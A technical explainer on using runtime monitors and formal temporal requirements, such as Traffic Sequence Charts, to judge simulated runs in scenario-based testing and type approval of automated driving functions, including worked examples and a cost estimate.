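# Runtime monitors in the scenario-based testing and approval of automated driving functions

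## How automated driving functions are tested and approved

An automated driving function is the software and hardware that perform the driving task without continuous human control. Regulations call the complete system an automated driving system, or ADS. Makers design each function for particular roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, which together form its operational design domain. A valet-parking function, for instance, may drive only inside a car park and at no more than 10 km/h. Before releasing a function to the public, its makers must show that it drives safely enough within its domain, and in much of the world a public authority must accept their evidence.

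Testing supplies a large part of the evidence for approving an automated driving function. Engineers run the function through thousands of simulated and real traffic situations, and a person or a program must decide whether it behaved as required in each one. A runtime monitor is a program that does this by checking a run of the system against a formally written requirement and returning a verdict.

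### Why distance driven is not enough

Testing an automated vehicle by driving it in ordinary traffic and counting failures would take years, because serious failures are rare, even among human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far an automated fleet would have to drive to show with statistical confidence that it matches that rate. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a failure, then the probability of n failure-free miles in a row is R to the power n, and a claim with confidence C needs n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) failure-free miles. For the human fatality rate and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have to go twelve and a half years without a fatality to reach that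 distance.

This is a lower bound. If the fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, its makers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars, to show this with 95% confidence and a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) cites another estimate, of at least 6.62 billion test kilometres.

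Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. The robotaxi operator Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported on an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Miles driven can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about injuries, at least where the gap to human drivers is this wide. But the fleet collects these miles in public service, after the decision to release. The evidence is also limited to the cities in the data, which have hardly any snow. Waymo treats the crash figures as a check after deployment and judges the readiness of each software release by other methods.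 It sets these out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is free of unreasonable risk.

### Four ways to describe a cut-in

Scenario-based testing puts an automated driving function through chosen situations instead of undirected mileage. A scenario describes how a traffic situation develops over time, and developers write scenarios at four levels of detail, called functional, abstract, logical and concrete. Functional scenarios use natural language. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines the other three levels mathematically. The table describes the same cut-in at each level, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

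| Level | What it contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | On a motorway, a car from the left lane moves in close ahead of the automated vehicle. |
| Abstract | Conditions in a formal language that a matching run must meet | At first the other car is in the left lane. Later it is in the automated vehicle's lane, less than 40 m ahead, with no vehicle in between. |
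| Logical | Parameters with ranges of values | Automated vehicle: 80–130 km/h. Other car: 60–120 km/h. Gap at the lane change: 10–40 m. Duration of the lane change: 2–6 s. |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 110 km/h, 90 km/h, 20 m, 3 s. |

The difference between the abstract and the logical level matters most for monitoring. To generate a concrete scenario from a logical one, the tester picks a value from each parameter range and starts the simulator. Generating thousands of them usually takes seconds. Deciding whether a recorded drive belongs to a logical scenario is much harder, because the tester has to find parameter values, and sometimes also models of the drivers, that would reproduce the drive. Neurohr and colleagues compare the worst cases to solving a non-linear partial differential equation.

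An abstract scenario only lists conditions, so a program can check a recorded drive from any source against them. Languages developed for abstract scenarios, such as the drawn Traffic Sequence Charts, are thus natural candidates for writing a monitor's requirements. Abstract scenarios can also be far more compact than logical ones. The same paper contains a proof that a single formula of fixed size can stand for 2ⁿ different runs of n steps, while a logical scenario would need a description that grows exponentially with n. Generating tests is harder, since a solver must first find a run that meets all the conditions, and for some formal languages no algorithm can do this in every case.

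In testing, a concrete scenario fixes the starting conditions and the behavior of the other vehicles. It leaves the automated vehicle's response open, because that response is being tested. A monitor evaluates the resulting run, which is one simulated or real drive recorded as values over time.

### From choosing scenarios to judging runs

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) divides scenario-based testing into steps. Experts first choose the classes of scenario, either from their own knowledge of traffic, laws and hazards or from recorded drives and accident data. Both sources have gaps, because experts overlook combinations and the data contain only what sensors captured in the places where they were used. The next step is to define the safety requirements that the function must meet in these scenarios.

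In the third step, testers derive a finite number of tests from each class. If a cut-in has four parameters and they try ten values of each, they get 10,000 concrete scenarios, and can still miss a failure that occurs between two neighbouring values. Testers therefore also draw values according to their frequency in real traffic, or use an optimisation program to search for dangerous combinations. They then run the tests in a simulator, on a proving ground or in a mixture of the two. Simulated results are only as reliable as the models of sensors, roads and other drivers used to produce them, so these models must be validated too. Finally, the testers evaluate the runs and add the results to the safety case.

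People do much of this work, including writing the pass criteria. Esen and Liao, who work for the automotive supplier DENSO, describe a valet-parking function in a car park where two pedestrians step out from between parked cars, the nearer one hiding the other. The safety goal is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. From this goal they derive requirements for single components. For example, the car must brake at 7 m/s² or more if it detects a pedestrian within a certain distance and with less than a certain time to collision. Their list of requirements gives the distance and the time as symbols, which somebody has to replace with numbers before a program can decide whether a run has passed.

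Testers then have to review the runs. Experts can watch a real test drive and judge it against a loosely worded requirement, such as "merges considerately". For large batches of simulated runs, testers have to translate such wording into measurable quantities and thresholds, as Neurohr and colleagues pointed out in 2020. A common quantity is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed. No single quantity is likely to capture every kind of danger, and the right threshold is seldom obvious. One proposal is to fit thresholds to scenarios that people have labelled by hand, which still requires human judgement, but at an earlier stage. The German research project PEGASUS suggested assessing each run for safety distances, collisions, causality and mitigation.

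Adding up the results also takes judgement. A pass rate of 99.9% may be good enough for a comfort function, but it is poor evidence of safety if the ten failures among 10,000 runs are collisions.

A failed run also needs an explanation. The function may have braked too late, the simulated car may have jumped sideways as no real car could, the scenario may have made a crash physically unavoidable, or the threshold may have been wrong. An engineer has to determine which of these happened before anyone repairs the function, since only the first points to a fault in it. A repair changes the software that passed the earlier tests, so much of the work has to be done again. The effort of judging one run therefore matters a great deal, because it is repeated for every run and again with every release.

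### What a runtime monitor decides

To hand the judging over to a program, the tester needs formal requirements, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Temporal logics are a family of such languages for statements about time. Three of their expressions go a long way in traffic:

- **Always:** "The automated vehicle always stays below the speed limit."
- **Eventually:** "The automated vehicle eventually comes to a stop in its parking bay."
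- **Within t seconds:** "Within five seconds of a cut-in, the automated vehicle restores a two-second gap to the car ahead."

A monitor can observe a run only up to the present moment, and later events may still determine whether the run meets the requirement. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) therefore defines the verdict over all possible continuations of the run. The verdict is satisfied if every continuation would meet the requirement, violated if none would, and inconclusive otherwise. It follows that a verdict of satisfied or violated never changes, a property that Bollig (2026) proves for monitors in general in *Runtime Verification*.

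The three expressions behave differently under this definition. One moment above the speed limit permanently violates the first requirement, but lawful driving cannot satisfy it while the run continues, because the car may speed in the next second. The "eventually" requirement is satisfied once the car stops in the bay, but a car still circling the car park has not violated it, because it may stop there later. A requirement with a time limit can be either satisfied or violated, since after a particular cut-in the gap either returns in time or it does not. Some requirements never receive a verdict. For example, "The vehicle will always, at some later time, return to the right-hand lane" can be neither confirmed nor ruled out, because any finite run could still continue in a way that satisfies or violates it. Adding a limit, such as sixty seconds, makes a violation detectable.

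The simplest monitor is a state machine with a few states, each assigned a verdict. For the rule that a two-second gap must be restored within five seconds of every cut-in, the monitor starts in a waiting state. A cut-in moves it to a second state and starts a five-second clock. If the gap is restored in time, the monitor returns to the waiting state; otherwise it moves to a third state, with the verdict "violated", and stays there. The other two states have the verdict "inconclusive".

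The monitor can only use what the recording contains. In the timed logic that Bollig presents, a formula describes only the recorded instants, not the time between them. If the simulator records values ten times a second, a car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres between entries, and the monitor misses any breach that begins and ends in that interval. It may then give a false pass, which is a verdict of satisfied on a run that broke the requirement. The reverse error, a verdict of violated on a run that met the requirement, is called a false alarm.

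A monitor can check a run while it is still in progress, which allows a tester to stop a simulation as soon as the verdict is final. It can also check the recording afterwards. If the tester treats the recording as complete, a requirement such as "always below the speed limit" can then be satisfied, because no continuation remains to be considered. Neurohr and colleagues note that this check is often computationally easier. However, a recording may end before a requirement is decided. If it stops three seconds after a cut-in and the gap has not yet returned, a requirement to restore the gap within five seconds is still open, and a program that reports a pass is assuming what happened in the two seconds that were not recorded. Some monitors also return a robustness value, which measures by how much the run meets or misses the requirement.

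Engineers use the word "monitor" both for systems that evaluate tests and for systems that trigger interventions in a moving car. In the valet-parking project, Esen and Liao built a monitor that watches the object detector while the car drives. When they placed an unknown object, such as an animal, in the car's path, the detector usually failed to recognise it. The monitor raised its estimate of the risk and signalled another component, which stopped the car. A monitor in a moving car has no access to the true position and type of every obstacle, whereas one that evaluates a simulated test can read them from the simulator. A false alarm in a test wastes an engineer's time, but in traffic it may cause sudden braking. A false pass in a test causes no immediate injury, but it may help an unsafe function reach the road.

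### Type approval and self-certification

Who must accept a test result depends on the country. In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs official approval of a vehicle type or system, called type approval or homologation, before selling it. The manufacturer applies to an approval authority, which in Germany is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt. On the authority's behalf, a technical service (a test organisation such as one of the German TÜV companies) examines the vehicle and documents, carries out or witnesses tests, and reports its findings. The authority then grants or refuses the approval, which covers all vehicles built to the same type. The UN regulation of June 2026 on automated driving systems follows this approach.

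In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the vehicles before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires operators of automated driving systems to report crashes. Some states, including California, require their own permits. Under this system, a company such as Waymo uses its own procedures to decide when a new software release is ready.

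A monitor's verdicts therefore have a different audience in each system. A manufacturer that certifies itself can adopt a monitor as an internal tool and answer for the consequences later. Under type approval, the manufacturer has to convince a technical service and an authority that the verdict is right, and they wrote neither the program nor, usually, the formal requirement behind it. How much work does a monitor save in writing criteria, reviewing runs and sorting failures, once the work of writing and checking that formal requirement is counted? What part could its verdicts play in an approval, and what evidence would justify a regulator in relying on them?

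## A monitor built from a drawn requirement

A car is driving in the right lane of an otherwise empty two-lane road, and an obstacle blocks its lane. The car should move to the left lane, pass the obstacle and return to the right lane in an orderly way and in less than 45 seconds, keeping a safe distance from the obstacle throughout. Before a program can check this, somebody has to define "orderly", set the safe distance and decide when the 45 seconds begin.

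Grundt, Köhne and colleagues (2022) made these decisions and built a monitor from them in *Towards Runtime Monitoring of Complex System Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions*. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), in the same Oldenburg institute as Neurohr and colleagues. They wrote the requirement themselves as an example rather than taking it from a regulation.

### Why the requirement is a drawing

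Requirements of this kind draw on several professions. Lawyers know when a car may cross into the other lane, psychologists know what other road users expect, and safety engineers know how much room the car needs. Few of them read temporal logic, so Grundt and colleagues used Traffic Sequence Charts, which show a requirement as a row of small bird's-eye sketches that software can translate into formulas. Neurohr and colleagues trace the language back to a 2014 "visual logic" meant to let systems engineers, traffic psychologists and safety engineers discuss motorway situations with one another. Damm and others developed it into Traffic Sequence Charts in 2017.

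In a Traffic Sequence Chart, the drawing itself is the formal requirement. Each sketch, called a spatial view, stands for a list of conditions that must all hold at the same instant. M-SDL and Scenic, two scenario languages for generating large numbers of tests, can also produce pictures, but those pictures illustrate a text and have no exact meaning of their own.

*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules for reading a spatial view. If one car symbol stands to the left of another, the whole of the first car must be to the left of the whole of the second. The drawn distance between symbols has no meaning, so the person drawing fixes a distance by adding a line with a number on it. Speeds appear as text, and colours only help to tell vehicles apart. By default the rules apply to every pair of symbols,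 so a carelessly placed parked car can add a condition that nobody intended. A dashed box around a symbol leaves its exact position open.

A lawyer looking at the obstacle chart will see at once that the car passes on the left. It is less clear whether the lawyer would notice an unintended condition. The best evidence on readability comes from maritime testing. Austel, Steidel and Westphal drew charts for two real test campaigns in *Formal Specification of Traffic Scenarios in Scenario-based Testing of Maritime Assistance Systems*. They argue that people without training in formal methods, including certification authorities, can read such charts more easily than formulas, but they did not test this by giving some readers charts and others text.

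Their account of how they arrived at the drawings is more persuasive. In one campaign the crew had instructions to pass two anchored ships on the starboard side, but the test engineer wanted one ship to disappear gradually behind the other, to see whether a camera system would still recognise it. Further interviews led to a drawing with three phases, the first of which alone represents six conditions, including a distance of 100 to 110 metres to the nearer ship. Anyone writing formulas would have had to ask the same questions, but a drawing has the advantage that the engineer can look at it and object.

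### Four views and a time limit

The obstacle chart consists of four spatial views in a fixed order. The names in the table are only labels.

| View | What must hold at that instant |
|---|---|
| Approach | The car is more than the safe distance behind the obstacle and points towards the left side of the road. |
| Left lane | The car is in the left lane. |
| Return | The car is at least the safe distance ahead of the obstacle and points towards the right side of the road. |
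| Right lane | The car is in the right lane, still at least the safe distance ahead of the obstacle. |

The safe distance is the distance the car covers in two seconds at its current speed. If the car brakes from 10 m/s to 5 m/s, the safe distance falls from 20 m to 10 m.

An hourglass symbol limits the whole sequence to 45 seconds. The clock starts when the requirement becomes active, as specified in the chart's header. A run satisfies the chart if there are times 0 = t₀ < t₁ < t₂ < t₃ < t₄ < 45 s such that Approach holds from t₀ until t₁, Left lane from t₁ until t₂, Return from t₂ until t₃ and Right lane from t₃ until t₄. The phases follow one another without a gap, so the car must already be in the left lane when Approach stops holding, which is easy to overlook in the drawing.

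Drawing the chart meant settling much that the original sentence left open. "Orderly" became the sequence of views and the direction the car points, and "always keeping a safe distance" became a condition in three of the four views. The fourth, Left lane, has no distance condition. It could hardly include the two-second distance, since a car cannot pass an obstacle while staying 20 m behind or ahead of it. Leaving it out is sensible, but it changes the meaning of "always", and a safety expert might have preferred a smaller distance for the moment of passing.

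Later work from the same institute did add one. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) formalises a similar manoeuvre, but with oncoming traffic. It divides the manoeuvre into five phases and requires the car to stay at least 2 m from the obstacle during the pass, and at least 30 m from the oncoming vehicle.

Taken literally, Approach must hold from the first instant, so the car must already be pointing left when the requirement becomes active. If a tester activated the requirement while the car was still driving straight ahead, 200 m from the obstacle, the car would fail immediately. Whoever sets up the tests therefore has to choose when to activate the requirement so that it fits the chart.

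### One part for space, one for time

The monitor of Grundt and colleagues has two parts, one for each level of the drawing. The first, Spatial View Recognition, deals with single instants. It receives data from the simulator or from sensors, such as the car's heading, and calculates whatever else the views need. For the obstacle chart, it calculates which lane the car is in and how far along the road the obstacle is. It then checks each view's conditions, which are comparisons between numbers, and passes on the time and a list of the views that hold. The list may be empty or contain several views. Because every view has its own identification number, the same component can serve many charts at once.

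The other part, Temporal Evolution Recognition, receives the lists and checks whether the views have occurred in the right order and in time. It does not handle distances or angles. For the obstacle chart, it is a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks that it can compare with fixed limits.

The automaton of Grundt and colleagues has to track every phase that the run might have reached. A phase remains possible while its view holds, and the next one becomes possible when its own view holds directly afterwards. Suppose the car is in the left lane, 30 m past the obstacle, and begins to steer right. The views for Left lane and Return now both hold. If the car straightens up for a second before steering right again, Return stops holding, but the run still meets the requirement because the car never left the left lane. A monitor that had switched permanently to Return would report a violation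 here.

The verdict follows from these possibilities. It is "satisfied" once the run has gone through all four phases in less than 45 seconds. Until then, it is "inconclusive" as long as at least one phase remains possible and time is left. In all other cases it is "violated".

Dividing the work this way keeps the time logic small and moves most of the effort to the geometry. On a bend, for example, "points towards the left" only makes sense relative to the direction of the road there. Saxena and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, later criticised Traffic Sequence Charts and related languages for handling curves poorly and for requiring constant processing of sensor signals before any condition can be checked. They propose a graph in which labelled links represent the relations directly, for example that a car is on a particular lane. Their program must find the required pattern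 inside a graph of the whole scene, a problem for which no fast general method is known. They concede that this limits the method's use while a car is driving.

Testers could also skip the drawing. Alves and Schwammberger write traffic rules directly as timed automata. They consider this an advantage over Traffic Sequence Charts because the rules can then be analysed with existing model checkers, programs that examine all possible behaviours of a model. However, a psychologist would probably find an automaton harder to discuss than a row of sketches.

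### Two runs at 10 m/s

Two invented runs show how the monitor reaches its verdicts. In each, the car drives at a steady 10 m/s, so the safe distance stays at 20 m. The clock starts when the car is 60 m behind the obstacle and begins to steer left. For simplicity, the example ignores the lengths of the car and the obstacle. In one run the car changes lane promptly, and in the other it takes two seconds longer.

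| Time | Prompt car | Verdict | Late car | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m behind, steering left: Approach | Inconclusive | 60 m behind, steering left: Approach | Inconclusive |
| 3 s | 30 m behind: Left lane | Inconclusive | 30 m behind, still in the right lane: Approach | Inconclusive |
| 4 s | 20 m behind: Left lane | Inconclusive | 20 m behind, still in the right lane: no view holds | Violated |
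| 5 s | 10 m behind: Left lane | Inconclusive | 10 m behind: Left lane | Violated |
| 9 s | 30 m ahead, steering right: Left lane and Return | Inconclusive | 30 m ahead, steering right: Left lane and Return | Violated |
| 12 s | 60 m ahead: Right lane | Satisfied | 60 m ahead: Right lane | Violated |

The prompt car passes the obstacle at 6 s and completes the sequence just after 12 s.

The late car reaches the 20 m limit at 4 s. Approach requires more than 20 m, so it no longer holds, and Left lane does not hold yet. No phase is possible, so the monitor reports the violation at once, 41 seconds before the deadline. From 5 s onwards both cars drive identically, and both return to the right lane before the deadline. A program that only checked whether the car had returned within 45 seconds would have passed both. The engineer can also use the time of the verdict to trace the cause to the four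 seconds during which the car steered left too slowly.

The deadline determines the verdict only when a car commits no earlier fault but fails to finish in time. A car travelling at 10 m/s in the left lane, still 30 m behind the obstacle after 44 s, cannot pass it and return in the remaining second. But Grundt and colleagues define the verdict over all continuations, including physically impossible ones in which the car leaps forward, so the monitor gives no verdict until 45 s. A monitor with assumptions about how cars move could reach a verdict sooner. Grosen (2024) demonstrates this effect more generally with a monitor for timed requirements that reaches earlier verdicts by using assumptions about the system.

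### What happens between two recorded values

The chart requires a view to hold at every instant of its phase, but a recording contains only separate instants and eventually stops. The successor to the 2022 paper, *Runtime Monitoring of Complex Scenario-based Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions* (Stemmer, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), addresses this difference. It defines the monitoring problem for Traffic Sequence Charts when the observations are finite and sampled, and discusses what the resulting verdicts contribute to testing a requirement.

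A small change to the late run shows why the definition needs this care. Suppose the simulator records ten values a second, and the car reaches the 20 m limit at 4.02 s but enters the left lane at 4.08 s. The value recorded at 4.0 s puts the car 20.2 m behind the obstacle, so Approach holds. At the next recorded value, at 4.1 s, the car is in the left lane. The recording misses the 0.06 s in which the car broke the requirement, so a monitor that checks only the recorded values gives a false pass.

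The 60 cm breach is too small to matter, but at 30 m/s and two recordings a second it could reach 15 m. A tester can guard against such errors with a margin. At 10 m/s and ten recordings a second, the car covers 1 m between recordings, so if every distance recorded during Approach is more than 21 m, the real distance cannot fall below 20 m before the next recording. The margin occasionally causes a false alarm, for instance when a car correctly changes lane at 20.5 m.

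Sampling can also cause a false alarm, even without a margin. If the simulator recorded the prompt car only every four seconds, the recording would show the car in the left lane at 4 s and 8 s and in the right lane at 12 s. Return, which lasts from 9 s to 12 s, would never appear, and a monitor that requires each view in turn would report a violation. Nobody samples a driving test this slowly, but ordinary sampling can still miss very short phases, such as a brief tap on the brakes.

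Every monitor for sampled data therefore needs an assumption about what happens between samples. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), which works with the standard scenario language OpenSCENARIO DSL, treats each value as constant until the next one arrives. This is easy to compute, but it would produce the false pass at 4.02 s. Grosen more cautiously describes each observation by a range of possible values and times, so that the monitor can account for the uncertainty.

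*A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) examines how far a sampled sequence preserves the truth of a timed formula about continuous signals. Its main results apply to formulas that do not nest temporal expressions. The obvious translation of the obstacle chart nests them: Approach holds until a moment from which Left lane holds until a moment from which Return holds, and so on. The results therefore do not carry over to it directly.

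Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026), who cite the DLR monitor in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, would start instead from the computers controlling a robot or a car, which read their inputs and write their outputs in cycles of fixed length. In their view, languages for deriving tests should reflect these cycles, and formal languages with smooth, continuous time should describe only the idealised physics. The argument is good where a requirement concerns what the software sends out and when. It is weaker for the obstacle chart, which concerns the car's position, because the car keeps moving between cycles.

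The end of a recording is less of a problem for this chart. After 45 seconds every run has satisfied or violated it, so the tester knows how long to record. Other charts have no such time limit. Grundt and colleagues mention the rule that a car must stay in its lane unless it has recently indicated a lane change. Like any "always" requirement, this rule can't be judged "satisfied" while the drive continues. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) proposes that in such cases the monitor report more than "inconclusive". It would also give the earliest time at which a conclusive verdict could come, or report that none ever will.

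### What the DLR group has shown

Grundt and colleagues tried their monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. In each run, a car approached an obstacle, and the program continuously calculated the car's direction, its distance from the obstacle and the safe distance at its current speed. The paper plots these values for one run that satisfies the chart and marks when each view holds. This shows that the two parts can work together on simulated data without sensor errors.

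Grundt and colleagues presented the nine-page paper, which they call a research preview, at a workshop in Berlin in September 2022. They describe the runs as exemplary but do not say how many there were. They report no computing times. They also report no comparison with human judges or another program, so the paper does not estimate how often the monitor is wrong.

It does list open problems. The monitor must become more efficient before it can check many views on a vehicle's limited hardware. Requirements can use only quantities that the available sensors can supply. The obstacle chart is also one of the simpler kinds, a single sequence. Charts can also contain alternatives, parallel strands, negations and if-then rules, and the authors had built the time-related part for only some charts. They were considering Petri nets, another kind of formal model, for a more general construction, and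 did not yet know which charts a program can monitor.

By 2025, Stemmer and colleagues were more confident, concluding that such monitors can be built effectively for realistic requirements and can make testing more efficient by assessing the driving function during the run. They stress that safe driving involves more than avoiding collisions, and that tests often still cover only simple technical requirements. DLR's *Scenario-based Monitoring*, however, describes the technology as an experimental proof of concept, which research projects are developing further, including as an online service and as a way to detect unfamiliar situations while driving.

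The 2022 paper argues that monitors for Traffic Sequence Charts could make scenario-based testing much more automated and efficient, and could thereby support homologation. Its evidence is the construction itself, the example and the runs in CARLA. The study did not involve an approval authority or a technical service, and it did not measure how much work the monitor saved. Efficiency is also far from enough for approval, since a faster test campaign does not show an authority that the verdicts are right. Even if the verdicts are right, they are limited evidence. *Runtime Monitoring*, an entry in a catalogue of testing methods from the Austrian Institute of Technology, warns that monitoring examines individual runs and cannot by itself establish that a system is correct.

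The drawing may be more useful to an authority than the time saved. An official who can read the chart can check what "satisfied" means before accepting it, and can notice, for instance, that the obstacle chart sets no minimum distance while the car is passing. But the computer runs a program derived from the drawing, so somebody still has to show that the two agree, including in the intervals between recorded values.

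## Automatic verdicts in simulation campaigns

For every run in a simulation campaign, a test team must determine whether the planned traffic situation occurred and whether the automated driving function behaved correctly in it. A monitor can help with both questions, but the work it saves and the consequences of a wrong verdict differ between them.

### Checking that the scenario took place

A cut-in test is worthless if the other car never cuts in. RoadLogic, an open-source program from TU Wien and the Austrian Institute of Technology, generates simulations from a written description and uses a monitor to throw out those that went wrong. The tester writes the description in OpenSCENARIO DSL, stating what should happen but leaving open how. For an overtake, one car must start 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, move to a lane further left, get ahead, and finish 5 to 10 m in front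 of the other car in the same lane. RoadLogic then works in five steps:

1. It translates the description into a state machine whose transitions carry these conditions.
2. It sets up a planning problem on a simplified road, with cells one metre long and one lane wide and with time passing in fixed steps, for example of one second. Here it adds rules that the description leaves out, for instance that cars must not collide.
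3. A solver called clingo searches for a plan that meets all the conditions in the right order. It adds time steps until it finds one.
4. FrenetiX, a motion planner, drives the simulated cars through the planned positions, now with realistic steering and acceleration.
5. A monitor checks the recorded run against the state machine from step 1. If the run does not match, RoadLogic discards it and makes a new plan.

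The final check is necessary because the plan is coarse. Cars that meet every condition on the grid may fail to meet one when they have to steer and accelerate like real vehicles.

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* describes experiments with seven scenarios: following, changing lane, avoiding a parked car and four kinds of overtaking. RoadLogic first generated ten simulations of each, most of them within minutes. All 70 passed the monitor, and the developers also inspected them by eye. However, the ten runs of a scenario differed little, because the solver tends to change only the last step of its previous plan. The developers therefore drew parameters such as the starting distances at random and requested 50 simulations of each scenario. The runs became much more varied, but some attempts ran out of time and some runs no longer matched their description. Without the monitor,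 somebody would have had to look through as many as 350 runs to find the ones that didn't match.

The developers also found a run that passed but was not an overtake in the usual sense. The faster car moved left and went past, but the slower car then moved into the left lane behind it. Both cars ended in the same lane with the faster one in front, as the description demanded. Adding two lines to keep the slower car in its lane fixed the description. The problem could not be seen from the verdict, so a person still has to check some of the runs that pass. These checks are also needed because RoadLogic derives both the plan and the monitor from the same state machine. If step 1 mistranslates the description, the program may generate the wrong scenario and then accept it.

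### Checking how the function behaved

FrenetiX drove all the cars in these experiments, so the verdicts don't show how well an automated driving function drives. An earlier study, co-written by one of RoadLogic's developers, did evaluate a driving function. In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA* (2020), Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros connected the CARLA simulator to rtamt, a library that turns formulas in signal temporal logic into monitors. This logic can express requirements on how quantities such as distance and speed behave over time. The simulator pauses after every step while the monitor calculates, so the monitoring does not disturb the run.

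They tested an adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a safe distance. Their main requirement was that the actual distance must always exceed

SD = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

where v is the speed of the following car and u that of the car ahead. The formula assumes that the car ahead brakes at up to B = 9.8 m/s², while the follower accelerates at up to a = 5.4 m/s² for a response time of ρ = 0.05 s and then brakes at only b = 2.9 m/s². If both cars travel at 10 m/s, SD is about 13.6 m. The robustness value is the actual distance minus SD, in other words the number of metres to spare.

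Zapridou and her colleagues used this number to choose between two controller settings. Both broke the requirement at the second traffic light, so a simple verdict of "violated" would not have distinguished them. With the first setting, the car broke it clearly and stayed in breach for more than 300 simulation steps, or 15 seconds. With the second, it fell slightly short and quickly recovered. In further similar drives, the problem recurred with the first setting but not with the second.

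Another requirement allowed the car ahead to be at most 1.5 m/s faster than the follower, unless the car ahead was far away or the follower was slowing down for a stop sign or a red light. The monitor still reported violations after stop signs and when lights turned green, because the car ahead pulled away first. Zapridou and colleagues judged these harmless. The runs did violate the formula, but it was stricter than intended, and an engineer who has to open such a run loses as much time as with any other false alarm.

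A campaign needs to check both the requirement and the scenario. Any run without a cut-in satisfies the requirement to restore a two-second gap after every cut-in, so passes may prove nothing unless somebody has confirmed that the cut-ins happened. The scenario check can also hide failures. If the function under test drives the overtaking car and never returns to its lane, the run doesn't match the description of an overtake, and a pipeline like RoadLogic's would discard the run that the engineers need to see. To avoid this, the tester should apply the scenario check only to the starting situation and the other vehicles.

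*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into the specification language by assigning each condition to one vehicle. In the paper's braking scenario, the car ahead must brake so hard that the tested car would hit it if it carried on as before, so the situation still counts as dangerous when the tested car responds well. Separate conditions govern that response, and they apply only from 0.6 s after the braking becomes noticeable.

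They also compared their monitor with independent checking programs that share none of its code. Of the 204 scenarios that the monitor accepted, 203 passed the other checks. But it rejected 81 of the 284 scenarios that those checks found valid, more than a quarter. When a computer generates scenarios, this strictness wastes some computing time. If a monitor of the function's behaviour wrongly rejected 81 runs, engineers would have to examine all of them unnecessarily.

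### A labour account

Whether a monitor saves work overall depends on a few quantities that a test team can estimate. In an invented example, a team simulates 1,000 runs for each software release and wants to check one requirement. A person needs two minutes to judge a run. Writing the formal requirement, debugging it on recorded runs and having a colleague check it takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes.

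| Item | Assumption | Minutes per release |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews no longer needed | 1,000 runs at 2 minutes | +2,000 |
| Examining false alarms | 20 runs at 20 minutes | −400 |
| Spot checks of passed runs | 50 runs at 2 minutes | −100 |
| Upkeep of the requirement | 5 hours | −300 |
| Net saving | | 1,200 |

The table leaves out genuine failures, because an engineer has to investigate those with or without a monitor. At 1,200 minutes per release, the team recovers its 2,400 minutes after two releases. More generally, the number of runs at which formalisation pays is

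N = F / (m − f·a − s·m − U/n),

where F is the time spent on formalisation, m the review time per run, f the share of runs with a false alarm, a the time to examine one, s the share of spot checks, U the upkeep per release and n the number of runs per release. With the numbers above, N = 2,400 / (2 − 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.3) = 2,000 runs.

The share of false alarms matters most. If it rises from 2% to 5%, the net saving falls to 600 minutes and the team needs four releases to break even. At 8% the saving disappears, and a team that simulates 1,000 runs per release never breaks even.

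Adding requirements makes this worse. A person can judge a run against ten requirements in one viewing, perhaps in four minutes instead of two, or 4,000 minutes per release. Ten monitors with 20 false alarms each would take the same 4,000 minutes, not counting upkeep. In practice many alarms have a common cause, as they did when the car ahead pulled away in CARLA, and an engineer who recognises it can deal with them together. But if the engineer adds an exception for every start from a traffic light, the monitor might also pass a car that responds too slowly.

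The account also assumes that people would otherwise watch every run, which many teams no longer do. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) describes a simple automatic check, whether the car went out of bounds, as widely used to pass or fail simulated runs, although it is unclear how well this check captures safety. A team that already has such a script gains less from a formal monitor. Suppose the script raises false alarms in 5% of runs and the monitor in 2%, and both need the same upkeep and spot checks. The monitor would then save 600 minutes per release and make up for the 40 hours after 4,000 runs. The monitor may still be worth having for the quality of the test, because it can check requirements about order and timing that the script cannot.

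Stopping a simulation as soon as the verdict is final saves machine time. For example, 1,000 runs of the obstacle manoeuvre at 45 seconds each amount to 12.5 hours of simulated driving. If 30 runs violate the requirement and the monitor stops each of them 30 seconds early, this saves only 15 minutes. If it also stops the other 970 when the car has completed the manoeuvre, after 12 seconds, this saves almost nine more hours. The tester can stop a run early only if no other requirement still needs a verdict, and a requirement such as "never collide" cannot be confirmed until the run ends. The time saved matters most on test rigs with real vehicle hardware, which cannot run faster than real time.

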